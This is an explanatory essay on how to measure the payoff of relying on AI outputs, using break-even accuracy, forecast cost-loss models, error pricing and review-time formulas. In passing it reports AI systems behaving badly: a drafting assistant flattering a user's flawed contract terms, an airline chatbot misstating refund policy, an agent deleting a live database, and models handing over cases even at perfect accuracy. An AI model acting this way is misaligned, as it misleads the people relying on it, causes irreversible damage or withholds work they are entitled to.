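# Measuring the Practical Payoffs of Relying on AI Outputs

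## What reliance is and what counts as a payoff

People and organisations use AI systems to draft contracts, answer customers, write software and forecast the weather. For each output, someone has to decide whether to use it as it stands, check it first, or do the work without it. Using it unchecked saves effort but lets some errors through, and spending time on checks would catch some of them. Which choice has the best payoff is partly an empirical question, and researchers in weather forecasting, economics and human-AI decision-making have developed ways to measure it.

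A lawyer who handles manufacturing contracts in China describes one such decision in Mondaq's *Your AI-Drafted China Contract Says It Needs A Lawyer. Listen To It*. A company used AI to draft a non-disclosure agreement so that it could share its product designs with a sourcing firm in Hong Kong. The draft left the dispute-resolution terms open. The company filled in the terms that seemed most favourable to it, asked the AI whether they worked, and got a reassuring answer. The final agreement fell under Texas law. The sourcing firm then passed the designs to a factory on the mainland, and after the relationship ended, the designs appeared online.

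The company now wanted a letter ordering the factory to stop, and the lawyer advised it not to pay for one. The factory had signed nothing. Hong Kong courts would not enforce an American court's order to stop the way they enforce a judgment for a fixed sum, and the agreement did not mention the tooling that the company wanted back. The lawyer's cases are composites with details changed, so this one illustrates a kind of failure but doesn't show how common it is. If the sourcing firm had behaved well, the company would have saved a legal fee and probably never learned that its agreement was nearly worthless.

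When the draft came back, the company could accept and sign it, pay someone who knew Chinese manufacturing contracts to check and repair it, or do the work without the AI by adapting an old form or having a lawyer write the agreement from scratch. The company accepted the draft. Asking the AI for a second opinion hardly counts as checking because, as the lawyer points out, an AI tool will produce a plausible defence of a choice the user has already made.

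Reliance means acting on an AI output, or letting it stand, when one could have checked it or done without it. Much reliance consists of doing nothing. For example, a manager who leaves an AI-written clause in the company's contract template relies on it every time the company signs a contract based on that template. Checking, which much of the literature calls verification, means trying to find out whether an output is right before acting on it.

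Reliance is also different from trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. For instance, someone who distrusts a system may still have to use it. The review defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines over-reliance more broadly to include delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable.

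The wider definition suits practical decisions better, because the narrow one classifies each case by how it turned out. Suppose a firm accepts a thousand routine drafts unread and three prove faulty. Under the narrow definition, the firm over-relied three times. But reading all thousand might have cost far more than the three mistakes did, in which case the firm chose well. Firms also seldom decide draft by draft. They follow a reliance policy, which is a written or unwritten rule for which outputs to accept unchecked, which to check, and which tasks to keep for people.

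### The comparison behind a payoff

The payoff of relying on an output is the benefit minus all the costs, compared with what would have happened in the same case without relying on it. That alternative outcome is called the counterfactual. Nobody observes it directly. For example, a company that signs one agreement can't see what would have happened if it had signed another.

The choice of counterfactual can change whether relying on an AI output counts as a gain or a loss. The AI draft was much worse than a specialist's agreement, which would have barred the sourcing firm from using the designs itself and made it answerable for what the factory did. But many small companies would never have hired a specialist. The same lawyer, in Mondaq's *AI Didn't Replace Lawyers. It Gave Us The 48-Page Contract*, recalls that before generative AI most non-lawyers modified an old agreement, downloaded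 a form or wrote something short, and that the results had serious holes. If the company would otherwise have used a downloaded form, the AI draft may have left it no worse off.

LegalBenchmarks.ai, which tests legal software, gave 30 real drafting tasks to 13 AI tools and to in-house commercial lawyers with an average of ten years' experience. LawNext's *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025) reports that the lawyers produced reliable first drafts 56.7% of the time, while the tools ranged from 44% to 73.3% and averaged 57%. Someone who saw only the tools' average might well decide to leave drafting to lawyers, and would gain almost nothing in accuracy. The tools date from 2025 and current models are stronger, while the lawyers' rate is less likely to change.

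Lawyers and the AI tools also made different kinds of errors. In one task that required company details from a screenshot, every tool got them wrong or incomplete, while a lawyer got them right. In another, a lawyer typed a 9% penalty instead of 10%, which none of the tools did. So switching between lawyers and AI tools changes which mistakes a firm has to look for, even when the total number of errors is the same.

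A payoff includes time, money and the work of checking, some of which are easier to count than others. Time is the simplest. In that benchmark, the lawyers took nearly 13 minutes per task and the tools took seconds. Money covers the price of the tool and any wages or fees it replaces. If someone has to read the draft, the time spent checking it reduces the time saved. The China lawyer complains that legal text has become almost free to produce while judgment costs as much as ever, and that a deal that once took five pages can now arrive as a 35-page contract, which gives someone 30 more pages to read.

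Quality is a separate payoff, because a draft can contain no outright mistake and still be poor. Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* describes an October 2026 experiment by the MIT economist David Autor and six Google researchers, who followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. Independent attorneys scored the drafts without knowing who had used the AI assistant. Access to the assistant raised quality by 0.34 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores spread) after ten days and by 0.38 after ninety.

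The researchers also gave the lawyers a later review task with no AI. Those with at least seven years' experience had improved, but the junior lawyers on average had not. Google funded the work and only 91 lawyers finished the full protocol, so the difference between senior and junior lawyers needs replication before anyone bases a training policy on it. Even so, a firm that scores only its drafts will miss any effect the tool has on its staff's skills.

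That leaves losses from errors and effects on other people. The losses tend to come late and unevenly, as with the leaked designs, and they often fall first on someone who never chose to rely on AI. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that they could claim a reduced bereavement fare after the purchase. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. A tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, and Barnes Law warns businesses not to assume that the AI supplier is responsible for wrong output. Without that ruling, the passenger would have borne the loss, and the airline's accounts could have shown only savings from the chatbot. Readers can learn little from a payoff figure unless they know whose gains and losses it includes.

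### Reliability describes the outputs alone

Reliability is how often, how consistently and how predictably a system's outputs are right, and how bad its failures are. It does not depend on who uses the system, what they do with its outputs, what the alternative was, or the consequences of a mistake. Reliability is therefore much easier to measure than a payoff, but the company cannot base its decision on reliability alone.

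A success rate leaves out much of the payoff, especially how severe the failures are. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) had four small, inexpensive models write contract clauses of 22 types, using prompts aimed at 34 known kinds of failure. They graded almost 9,000 clauses on a five-level scale and gave each clause the grade of its worst defect rather than an average, because good grammar does not make an unenforceable liability waiver usable. On that scale, 23.9% of the clauses were ready for use, 22.9% were problematic or potentially unenforceable, and seven clauses fell into the worst class. Someone deciding whether to send clauses out unread needs to know both how common serious defects were and how rare the worst ones were, which an average score would hide.

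These are stress-test results from lightweight models. Three AI models graded the outputs, including one of the four being tested, and people reviewed only about a tenth of them. The percentages are a poor guide to how often an ordinary contract goes wrong. Even an exact failure rate would not measure the payoff, because an unenforceable clause may do no harm if nobody disputes the contract, but it can remove the company's only protection in a contract like the one with the sourcing firm.

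### Murphy's three kinds of goodness

The same gap appeared earlier in weather forecasting, where forecasters and the people who used their forecasts disagreed about which ones were good. In *What is a good forecast?* (1993), Allan Murphy argued that "good" covered three separate things.

Murphy called the first consistency, which is the match between a forecaster's best judgment and the forecast they issue. A forecaster who privately puts the chance of rain at 40% but announces 60% to be safe is inconsistent, even if it rains. Quality is the match between the forecasts and the weather that followed. Value is the benefit, economic or otherwise, that decision makers get from using the forecasts. Brooks and Doswell (1996) restated value as the benefits "(or losses)" to users, a useful addition because people can end up worse off by relying on a forecast.

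*Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022) explains that nobody else can directly assess consistency, the match between a forecast and the forecaster's judgment, because that judgment exists only in the forecaster's mind. This sense of consistency has little to do with the "consistently" in the definition of reliability above, which concerns whether a system performs equally well from one occasion to the next.

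In forecasting, quality corresponds closely to reliability, and value to payoff. *Wind Energy* (2013), a review of wind power forecasting, treats quality as how well forecasts describe events, regardless of how anyone uses them, and value as the gain from considering them when making a decision. The review adds that nobody had clearly shown how better forecast quality leads to added value, especially where users make poor use of the forecasts.

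JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a reference site that meteorologists maintain on how to evaluate forecasts, gives examples of forecasts whose quality and value differ. In one, a detailed model predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region, and storms do form there, but not in the spots it predicted. Most standard measures would score that forecast as poor, yet it could be very valuable to someone writing the public forecast. In another, a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but almost no value, because everyone already expected clear skies and nobody does anything differently.

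As the Sahara case shows, a forecast creates value by changing a decision. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) builds an evaluation method on this. Evaluators can count the farmers who changed a decision because of the forecast, instead of measuring payoffs directly. Under the paper's assumptions, that number is a lower bound on how many farmers benefited. Without those assumptions, a changed decision may not be a benefit. For example, the company with the non-disclosure agreement signed without seeing a lawyer because of an AI output, and was worse off as a result.

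JWGFVR's other example is fog at airports. When missing fog would have serious consequences, forecasters may be right to predict it too often, even if this causes false alarms. Doing so lowers the forecast's quality by most measures but raises its value to the airport. It would lower the value for a user who is harmed more by false alarms, and a single yes-or-no forecast can't be biased to suit both users. Probabilities avoid this problem because, as the monsoon paper notes, individual farmers can use the same probability differently according to their circumstances.

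By 1993, studies had found a nonlinear relation between a forecast's quality and its value. Murphy warned that higher quality might not always bring higher value unless evaluators accounted for the many aspects of quality. A forecast can improve on the measure someone tracks and still become less useful. Later comparisons of forecast accuracy with profit found the two only weakly related.

### Two meanings of "reliability"

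"Reliability" has a different meaning in forecasting than in AI evaluation, which can confuse readers. Among the nine attributes of forecast quality that Murphy described, reliability is the average agreement between forecast values and observed values. For probabilities, this means checking whether events forecast at 20% happen about 20% of the time. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* applies this test to a crowd of forecasters and uses "reliability" and "calibration" as synonyms.

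From here on, "calibration" refers to that property, the match between stated confidence and actual success, so that outputs given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. "Reliability" keeps its wider sense. The difference matters in practice because a well-calibrated source can be nearly useless. In a made-up year of weather that JWGFVR uses for practice, rain falls on 105 of 365 days. A forecaster who announced a 29% chance of rain every morning would be almost perfectly calibrated but would never help anyone decide which day to bring an umbrella.

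Few organisations know the payoff of the AI they already use. In Axiom's *2026 Legal AI Survey Report* (2026), 83% of 528 in-house legal leaders could not measure whether their spending on AI was working. Axiom supplies legal staff to such departments and stands to gain from their doubts about AI, but the figure is plausible because a payoff is much harder to observe than an error. Buyers can usually get some reliability data, such as a benchmark score or an error rate from a pilot. The two questions are therefore how to estimate a payoff when no one can observe what would have happened without the AI, and under what conditions reliability data can stand in for that estimate.

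## Calculating an expected payoff from error rates and costs

To turn a success rate into a payoff, someone has to put values on right and wrong outputs. Suppose a fraction p of a system's outputs are right. Using a right output unchecked brings a gain B, using a wrong one brings a loss L, and the best alternative has a value A. Unchecked outputs are then worth pB − (1 − p)L each on average, and relying on them pays when

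pB − (1 − p)L > A

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p(B + L) > A + L, so the success rate has to exceed

break-even accuracy = (A + L) / (B + L)

Break-even accuracy is the success rate at which relying on a system pays exactly as much as the best alternative.

A company that uses AI to answer customers' emails might save $10 of staff time with each good reply and lose $200 in refunds and apologies with each wrong one. If it measures payoffs against having its staff write the replies, A is 0. Break-even accuracy is then 200/210, or 95.2%, which allows one error in every 21 emails. At 95% accuracy, the company would lose 50 cents per email, because good replies would save an average of $9.50 per email and wrong ones would cost $10. At 99%, it would gain $7.90 per email.

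Break-even accuracy also depends on A, the payoff of the best alternative. If the company could send a standard template that saves $5 and never goes wrong, A would be 5 and break-even accuracy would rise to 97.6%. If the template saved $10, no success rate would be high enough to justify using the AI. When the best alternative loses money, A is negative and a less accurate system can be worth using.

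AI researchers have derived the same rule for when a model should answer a question and when it should decline or pass the case to a person. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a right answer 1 point, no answer 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model should then answer only if its chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 75% when a wrong answer loses 3 points. Ordinary accuracy scoring sets L to 0, so guessing raises a model's expected score however unsure it is.

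*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) counts the cost of handing a case to a person and sets the confidence threshold for acting at 1 minus that cost divided by the cost of an error. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines a reward for right answers with a penalty L for errors and a penalty R for refusing unnecessarily, which gives a threshold of (L − R)/(1 + L). If L is 5, a model should be at least 83% sure before answering when R is 0, but only 50% sure when R is 2. All of these thresholds are the break-even formula with different values for A and B.

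Even a small loss per error can reverse a ranking based on accuracy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, the older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. If a right answer is worth $1 and declining is worth nothing, o4-mini is the better choice only if an error costs less than about 4 cents. At 50 cents per error, o4-mini would lose $13.50 per hundred questions, while gpt-5-thinking-mini would gain $9. At $1 per error, using either model would lose money.

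### The cost-loss model

Weather forecasters have used a closely related model since the early twentieth century. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes a user who can pay to protect against bad weather, such as a highway authority that decides each evening whether to grit the roads. Gritting costs C whatever the weather. If the authority doesn't grit, it loses L if ice forms and nothing otherwise.

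Without forecasts, the authority knows only the base rate o, which is the fraction of nights with ice. It can grit every night for C, or never grit and lose oL per night on average, and it will choose whichever is cheaper. With perfect forecasts it would grit only on icy nights, at an average cost of oC. The value score V compares the saving from actual forecasts with the saving from perfect ones:

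V = (cost without forecasts − cost with actual forecasts) / (cost without forecasts − cost with perfect forecasts)

The cost with actual forecasts depends on two error rates. The hit rate H is the fraction of icy nights for which forecasters predicted ice, and the false alarm rate F is the fraction of ice-free nights for which they predicted it. Writing α for the ratio C/L, the score becomes

V = [min(α, o) − Fα(1 − o) + Ho(1 − α) − o] / [min(α, o) − oα]

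Perfect forecasts score 1, and forecasts that save nothing score 0. Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001) explain in *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* that a negative score means the user would have paid less by ignoring the forecasts and following the base rate.

Suppose ice forms on 30 of 100 nights, and forecasters have a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.2. They predict ice on 24 of the 30 icy nights and on 14 of the 70 others. An authority that follows every forecast therefore grits the roads on 38 nights and leaves them untreated on 6 icy nights. The table compares the costs over those 100 nights for two authorities that each lose $100 on an untreated icy night but pay different amounts for gritting.

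| Policy over 100 nights | Gritting costs $30 (C/L = 0.3) | Gritting costs $70 (C/L = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Never grit | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Grit every night | $3,000 | $7,000 |
| Follow perfect forecasts | $900 | $2,100 |
| Follow the actual forecasts | $1,740 | $3,260 |
| Value score V | 0.6 | −0.29 |

The same forecasts save one authority $1,260 but cost the other $260. Ice followed only 24 of the 38 warnings, or 63%, so the second authority pays $70 per warning to avoid an average loss of $63. Ice also formed on 6 of the 62 nights without a warning, or about 10%, so an authority with very cheap grit should treat the roads on those nights too. Acting on every forecast pays only for users whose C/L is between about 0.10 and 0.63.

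CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, notes that V is highest for users whose C/L equals the base rate. For them, V equals H − F, which is 0.6 here. H − F is a common measure of forecast skill, so a skill score can measure the payoff to these users while giving little information about anyone else's.

Richardson found a similar pattern in five-day rain forecasts from the winter of 2001–02. Users with a C/L of about 0.3 could get up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, while those below 0.2 or above 0.6 got nothing. In the few studies of actual users, most ratios were low, such as 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. The rain result doesn't apply directly to these users, because they face different weather events with different base rates, but it shows how easily a forecast can have no value for its potential users.

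The model applies to AI if the bad event is a wrong output, protection is checking the output or giving the task to a person, and the forecast is a flag on outputs that look doubtful. H is then the share of wrong outputs that are flagged, and F is the share of right outputs that are flagged. A team may need to check unflagged outputs too if its checks cost far less than its errors, but it may lose money by checking every flagged output if its checks cost nearly as much as its errors.

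The basic model assumes that protection always works, but this is often untrue of checking. Zhu and colleagues allow for a part of the loss that protection can't prevent. That part drops out of V because the user suffers it under every policy, so L should include only the loss that a check would prevent.

None of this was standard practice outside meteorology. *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* argues for judging forecasts by the decisions they inform, and found that textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mentioned the idea.

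### Why probabilities serve more users than warnings

As with fog forecasts for airports, no single yes-or-no forecast of ice suits every user, but a probability lets each user apply their own threshold. If the chance of ice is q, gritting costs C, and ice on untreated roads causes a loss of L, then leaving the roads alone costs qL on average, so an authority should grit when q exceeds C/L. With a loss of $100, an authority that pays $30 for gritting should act when the chance of ice exceeds 30%, and one that pays $70 should act only when it exceeds 70%.

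Forecasters could make the warnings in the example more useful by replacing "ice" with "63% chance of ice" and "no ice" with "10% chance". The authority with expensive grit would see that 63% is below its 70% threshold, never grit, and avoid the $260 loss. But it would gain from the forecasts only if they distinguished nights with a 90% chance of ice from nights with a 50% chance.

Zhu and colleagues tested how much users gain from such distinctions by comparing a single detailed forecast with an ensemble of 14 coarser forecasts, each started from slightly different conditions. The share of the 14 that predict an event gives a rough probability. The two options needed similar amounts of computing. One day ahead, the ensemble had more value for most users, except those with a C/L between about 0.2 and 0.5. Five days ahead, it had more value for virtually everyone. The ensemble did better partly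 because users could choose their own thresholds and partly because it could separate predictable days from unpredictable ones, so the comparison overstates what a change of format alone would achieve.

The probabilities also have to be calibrated. When half the ensemble predicts an event, it might happen only 40% of the time, and a user with a threshold of 45% would protect when they shouldn't. Zhu and colleagues used results from February 1999 to correct for this in forecasts for April to June. CAWCR warns that thresholds chosen from past performance can work less well later if conditions change or the past sample was too small.

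The same reasoning applies to AI models that decide when to involve a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, along with a figure for the likely accuracy of a prediction. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model switched from handing over most cases to acting on most of them itself. GPT-5-mini switched at about 53% and GPT-5-nano at 91%, while the trend for two other models implied that they would hand over most cases even at perfect accuracy. A company that lets a model decide when to ask for help is therefore using a threshold it didn't choose.

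Telling a model the costs helped somewhat. When an error cost four times as much as handing the task over, the right confidence threshold was 75%, and GPT-5-mini made the lower-cost choice in 64.7% of cases by default. That rose to 87.1% when its instructions included the cost ratio and it had more time to reason. The models tested were mostly small or older, so current ones may do better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also proved that a consistent bias in a model's confidence raises expected costs even when the threshold is right, and that larger biases raise them more.

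### Pricing errors, delay and abstention

Choosing between AI systems involves the same trade-off with more terms, since a more accurate model often costs more and takes longer. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put everything into dollars. Each question earns a system a reward, which is always negative because it counts only costs:

reward = −(generation cost + price of delay × delay + price of error × error + price of abstention × abstention)

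Error is 1 if the answer is wrong, abstention is 1 if the system gives no answer, and each is 0 otherwise. The price of an error is the amount a user would pay to avoid one. The user estimates the average reward for each system and picks the system with the highest average.

Zellinger and Thomson applied this to MATH, a set of mathematics problems, using 500 questions with numerical answers at each of three difficulty levels. They compared three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with three models that reason more briefly. *White Elephants and Cash Cows* (Zellinger, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the same study, reports error rates on the hardest questions of 2.8% to 5.8% for the reasoning models and 22% to 30.6% for the others. The reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to ten times as long.

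According to the paper's abstract and conclusion, if delay costs nothing, reasoning models are the better choice once an error costs more than $0.01. In its detailed results, the crossover is higher, at $0.20 for questions of medium difficulty and $0.14 for the hardest. On the hardest questions, reasoning models made about 21 fewer errors per hundred, so a crossover of $0.14 means that each answer cost roughly $0.03 more. These amounts are tiny compared with the value of most human work. Redoing a five-minute task because of a mistake costs more than $0.20 at any wage above $2.40 an hour.

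Delay changes the result more than the price of the model does. When a minute of waiting cost up to $5, reasoning models were generally better only if an error cost more than $10. At $10 a minute, or a wage of $600 an hour, an error had to cost more than $100.

The study also tested cascades, in which a cheaper model answers first and passes the question to a stronger one when its confidence is low. If delay is ignored, sending every question straight to the strong model was generally better once an error cost more than $0.10. The exception was a cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B, which beat the strong model alone in most scenarios, even with errors priced at $10,000. Llama had the highest error rate of the six models but was unusually good at detecting its own wrong answers. It also graded the answers in the study, which may have biased the results in its favour, although Zellinger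 and Thomson think the effect was small.

They conclude that anyone automating meaningful human work should usually choose the most powerful model available. The dollar figures come from mid-2025 models and prices, and from questions the models may have seen in training, so a buyer today would have to recalculate them. The reasoning still applies as long as answers cost much less than errors.

The formula can rank AI systems and show whether to use one at all. Suppose a person would handle a task for $20 if the AI abstained, each AI answer costs $1 including delay, and an error costs another $100. Relying on the AI is cheaper when $1 plus the expected cost of errors is less than $20, which requires a success rate above 81%.

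### Where the gains and losses come from

The formulas are simple, and most of the difficulty is in estimating B and L. For whole workflows, *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) proposes counting the value of staff time saved, the cost of errors avoided and any extra revenue as benefits. It counts computing, tools, human oversight and the expected loss from wrong actions as costs. It recommends measuring every item in a pilot, because a vendor's demonstration can't provide any of these figures.

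Losses are the hardest item to measure this way. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) points out that the benefits of automation build up gradually over many successes, while the losses from failure can be sudden and hard to reverse, as when an AI agent deletes a company's live database. A pilot of a few hundred tasks could measure the time saved quite well but include no serious failures.

An analyst can estimate a loss before it happens by breaking it into parts. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) multiplies the chance of a failure by the chance that a failure causes harm and by the average severity of the harm. If one faulty contract clause in ten leads to a dispute and a dispute costs $20,000, the expected loss L is $2,000 per faulty clause. The chance that a failure causes harm depends on how much people supervise the system, so L can rise when a company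 removes a reviewer even if the AI's error rate stays the same.

Zellinger and Thomson work through an example for medical diagnosis. They take the average cost of a malpractice suit as $500,000 and assume that a genuine error lies behind two thirds of suits. They estimate one suit per 100,000 diagnoses and one error per 100 diagnoses. The chance that an error leads to a suit is then 2/3 × (1/100,000) ÷ (1/100), or about 1 in 1,500, which makes the price of an error $333. (They introduce the estimate as "about $1,000", but their own numbers give $333.)

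The method is useful, but this result is a poor guide to what a misdiagnosis costs. Assuming that every claim ends in an average payout makes it too high, while leaving out harm to patients who never sue probably makes it far too low. It estimates the doctor's legal exposure, so a hospital that used it as L would count only its own side's losses. The result also depends heavily on a guess at how often doctors err. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 diagnoses, the same calculation would give $3,333.

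When dollar figures are hard to defend, comparisons can at least rank questions by how much harm a wrong answer would do. For UtilityBench, a set of 15,000 questions, Lei and colleagues had AI judges compare four questions at a time and pick the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm. They converted these choices into a harm score for each question. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the AI ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with a ranking from 25 human judges, which is good enough to separate trivial questions from serious ones but not to order questions with similar stakes.

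The simple rule uses one success rate and one loss, which causes a problem when stakes vary from question to question. If a system makes more mistakes where they cause larger losses, multiplying its average error rate by the average loss gives the wrong answer. In UtilityBench, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Gemini 3.6 Flash in subjects where errors had minor consequences, but lost more where errors were serious. A company can reduce this problem by grouping tasks with similar stakes and calculating a break-even accuracy for each group.

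Averages can also mislead within a group when a few errors cost far more than the rest. Suppose 99 of every 100 errors cost $100 each and the other costs $100,000. The average loss per error is $1,099, so if each correct output gains $10, the break-even accuracy is 99.1%. Someone who had seen only the $100 errors would estimate it at 90.9%.

Even a correct average can mislead if the user cares about more than the long-run total. Considering only the total is reasonable for someone making thousands of small decisions, but not for a company that a single error could bankrupt. Richardson suggests replacing money with utility, a measure of how much each outcome matters to the user, so that a ruinous loss can count for more than its dollar value. Zhu and colleagues add that some losses, such as deaths, have no obvious dollar value.

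### Testing how much the estimates matter

The loss L is usually uncertain, so the table shows how much the decision depends on it. It gives the break-even accuracy for three losses and three values of the alternative, assuming a correct output gains $10.

| Loss from an error | Alternative worth −$5 | Alternative worth $0 | Alternative worth $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
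| $200 | 92.9% | 95.2% | 97.6% |
| $2,000 | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

The accuracy a system needs depends heavily on the value of the alternative when errors cause small losses. If errors cause large losses, the system needs close to 100% accuracy whatever the alternative. The main problem is then finding out whether it reaches that accuracy, which can take a very large number of test cases.

Starting from the success rate and solving for the loss is often easier. Rearranging the rule shows that unchecked use pays as long as L is below (pB − A)/(1 − p). For the company answering emails, a system that is right 98% of the time is worth using while an error costs less than $490. If the company is confident that errors cost between $100 and $300, it doesn't need a better estimate. It is also worth testing a range of success rates, because the limit is about $323 at 97% and $990 at 99%.

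When several prices are uncertain, Zellinger and Thomson recommend calculating the best system for every combination in a grid, and they note that the same system often wins across a wide range. Lei and colleagues similarly varied the penalty for an unnecessary refusal, which they had set at 2. Their ranking of 20 models barely changed for values between 0.5 and 4 but changed substantially from 16 upwards, where models that attempted more questions moved up. A buyer who would put the penalty between 1 and 3 could use the ranking without knowing the exact figure, while one who might face a penalty of 20 would need to estimate it before choosing a model.

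## The cost of checking and redoing work

Checking an AI output takes time whether or not the output is right, and when it is wrong, someone still has to do the work. Checking and redoing work can together use up most of the time that an AI system appears to save.

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of the saving is left after checking and redoing work. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, with deliverables such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled AI and human deliverables and said which they preferred.

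A model's win rate, w, is the share of these comparisons that it wins. The published figures appear to count ties as wins, because the 39.0% used for GPT-5 in the calculation is close to the 38.8% of tasks that CoinGeek reported at the launch as wins or draws.

### Trying the model first

Suppose an expert asks a model for a deliverable, reviews it, and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. Then

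expected time = model time + review time + (1 − w) × human time

Experts reported taking 404 minutes per task on average, and a review took 109 minutes. Trying the model therefore takes at least 109 minutes every time and saves 404 minutes in a fraction w of cases, where w is the win rate. It saves time overall when w × 404 is more than 109, or when w is above about 27%. It saves money when w is above about 24%, because the work costs $361 and the review $86.

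GPT-5 produced a deliverable in about four and a half minutes, 90 times faster than an expert. But reviewing it took another 109 minutes, and in 61% of cases the expert then had to redo the work, which took 404 minutes. The expected total was 360 minutes, so using GPT-5 was only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI.

The expert could instead reject a poor result and ask again, as often as necessary. If every try has the same independent chance of success, the expert needs 1/w tries on average, so

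expected time = (model time + review time) / w

For GPT-5 this comes to 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast as working alone. The break-even win rate is the same as for a single try, because each new try has the same odds of success and takes the same time as the first. More tries increase the time saved above that rate and the time lost below it. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of comparisons, so one try would have slowed an expert to 0.87 times their normal speed, and repeated tries to 0.46 times.

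These 2025 results are out of date. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) lists win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last three rows of the table use these rates in the same formulas, with the 2025 times for experts and the assumption that each model runs for as long as GPT-5 did.

| Model | Wins or ties | Speed with one try | Speed with repeated tries |
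|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 1.6× | 2.4× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 2.1× | 2.9× |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 2.3× | 3.0× |

The table stops at April 2026 because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September launch page for a stronger model, lists no GDPval score. Running times may also have changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) counted 24 turns per GDPval task for GPT-6 Astra and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1, so models with similar abilities can take very different numbers of turns. If GPT-5.5 needed an hour per task, trying it once would make the expert 1.8 times as fast instead of 2.3 times, although the expert could do something else during that hour.

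Further improvements in win rates can't speed up the work much more. Even if a model always matched the expert, the review would still take 109 minutes, so the work would be only about 3.6 times as fast. Review made up 30% of the expected time with GPT-5 and 62% with GPT-5.5.

Skipping the review is sometimes the right choice. With GPT-5.5, about 15% of deliverables are worse than the expert's, so a company spends about $570 on reviews for each inferior one it finds, and then $361 to redo the work. Even if reviewers catch every inferior deliverable, reviewing saves money only when letting one through would cost more than about $930. With GPT-5, that threshold was about $500. The threshold is higher for a better model because each review is less likely to find a problem.

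### What the formula leaves out

Some of the omissions make AI look less useful than it is. The formula includes time to review the model's work but not the expert's, although supervisors often review experts too. It also assumes the expert's own work is always good enough, and that every new try is as likely to succeed as the last. An expert who has seen what went wrong can improve the prompt, and will probably review the second version faster.

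The formula also treats every deliverable that lost to the expert's as useless. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5's losing deliverables, and the most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the human version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", which corresponds to about 18% of everything GPT-5 produced. If experts had redone only the tasks rated "bad" or "catastrophic", they would have worked 2.2 times as fast as without AI, instead of 1.12 times.

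Severe mistakes can erase the savings from using AI. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures, or about one in 55 of all its deliverables, as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. With one try per task, GPT-5 saved an average of $54 per task. If reviewers missed one in ten of the catastrophic deliverables, an average cost of about $30,000 per miss would cancel that saving.

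Missed errors are hard to notice because they make careless reviewers look more productive to a manager who tracks only time. If reviewers catch only 70% of GPT-5.5's inferior deliverables, they redo fewer tasks, and their speed rises from 2.3 to 2.6 times that of an expert working alone. But 4.5% of deliverables then go out with unnoticed problems.

Averages are misleading here for the same reason as when stakes vary from task to task. Win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer, so the formula overstates the saving. The error can be larger in the formula for repeated tries. If a model always succeeded on half the tasks and never on the other half, the formula would give an expected time of about 227 minutes, but an expert who kept retrying the model on a task it always failed would never finish. It makes sense to set a limit on the number of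 tries before starting.

Writing the prompt takes time as well. Glyph (2025), in *The Futzing Fraction*, a programmer's essay on whether generative AI is worth its cost, adds this to a similar formula:

futzing fraction = (writing time + model time + checking time + price of the model in minutes) / (success rate × human time)

Using the AI saves time if the fraction, the average time to get a successful output divided by the time a person needs to do the task, is below 1. In one example, a task takes a person 45 minutes, and each AI attempt takes five minutes to prompt, one to run and five to check. The fraction is 0.49 if half the attempts succeed and 0.98 if a quarter do. If only a fifth succeed, it is 1.22, and using the AI takes longer than doing the task by hand.

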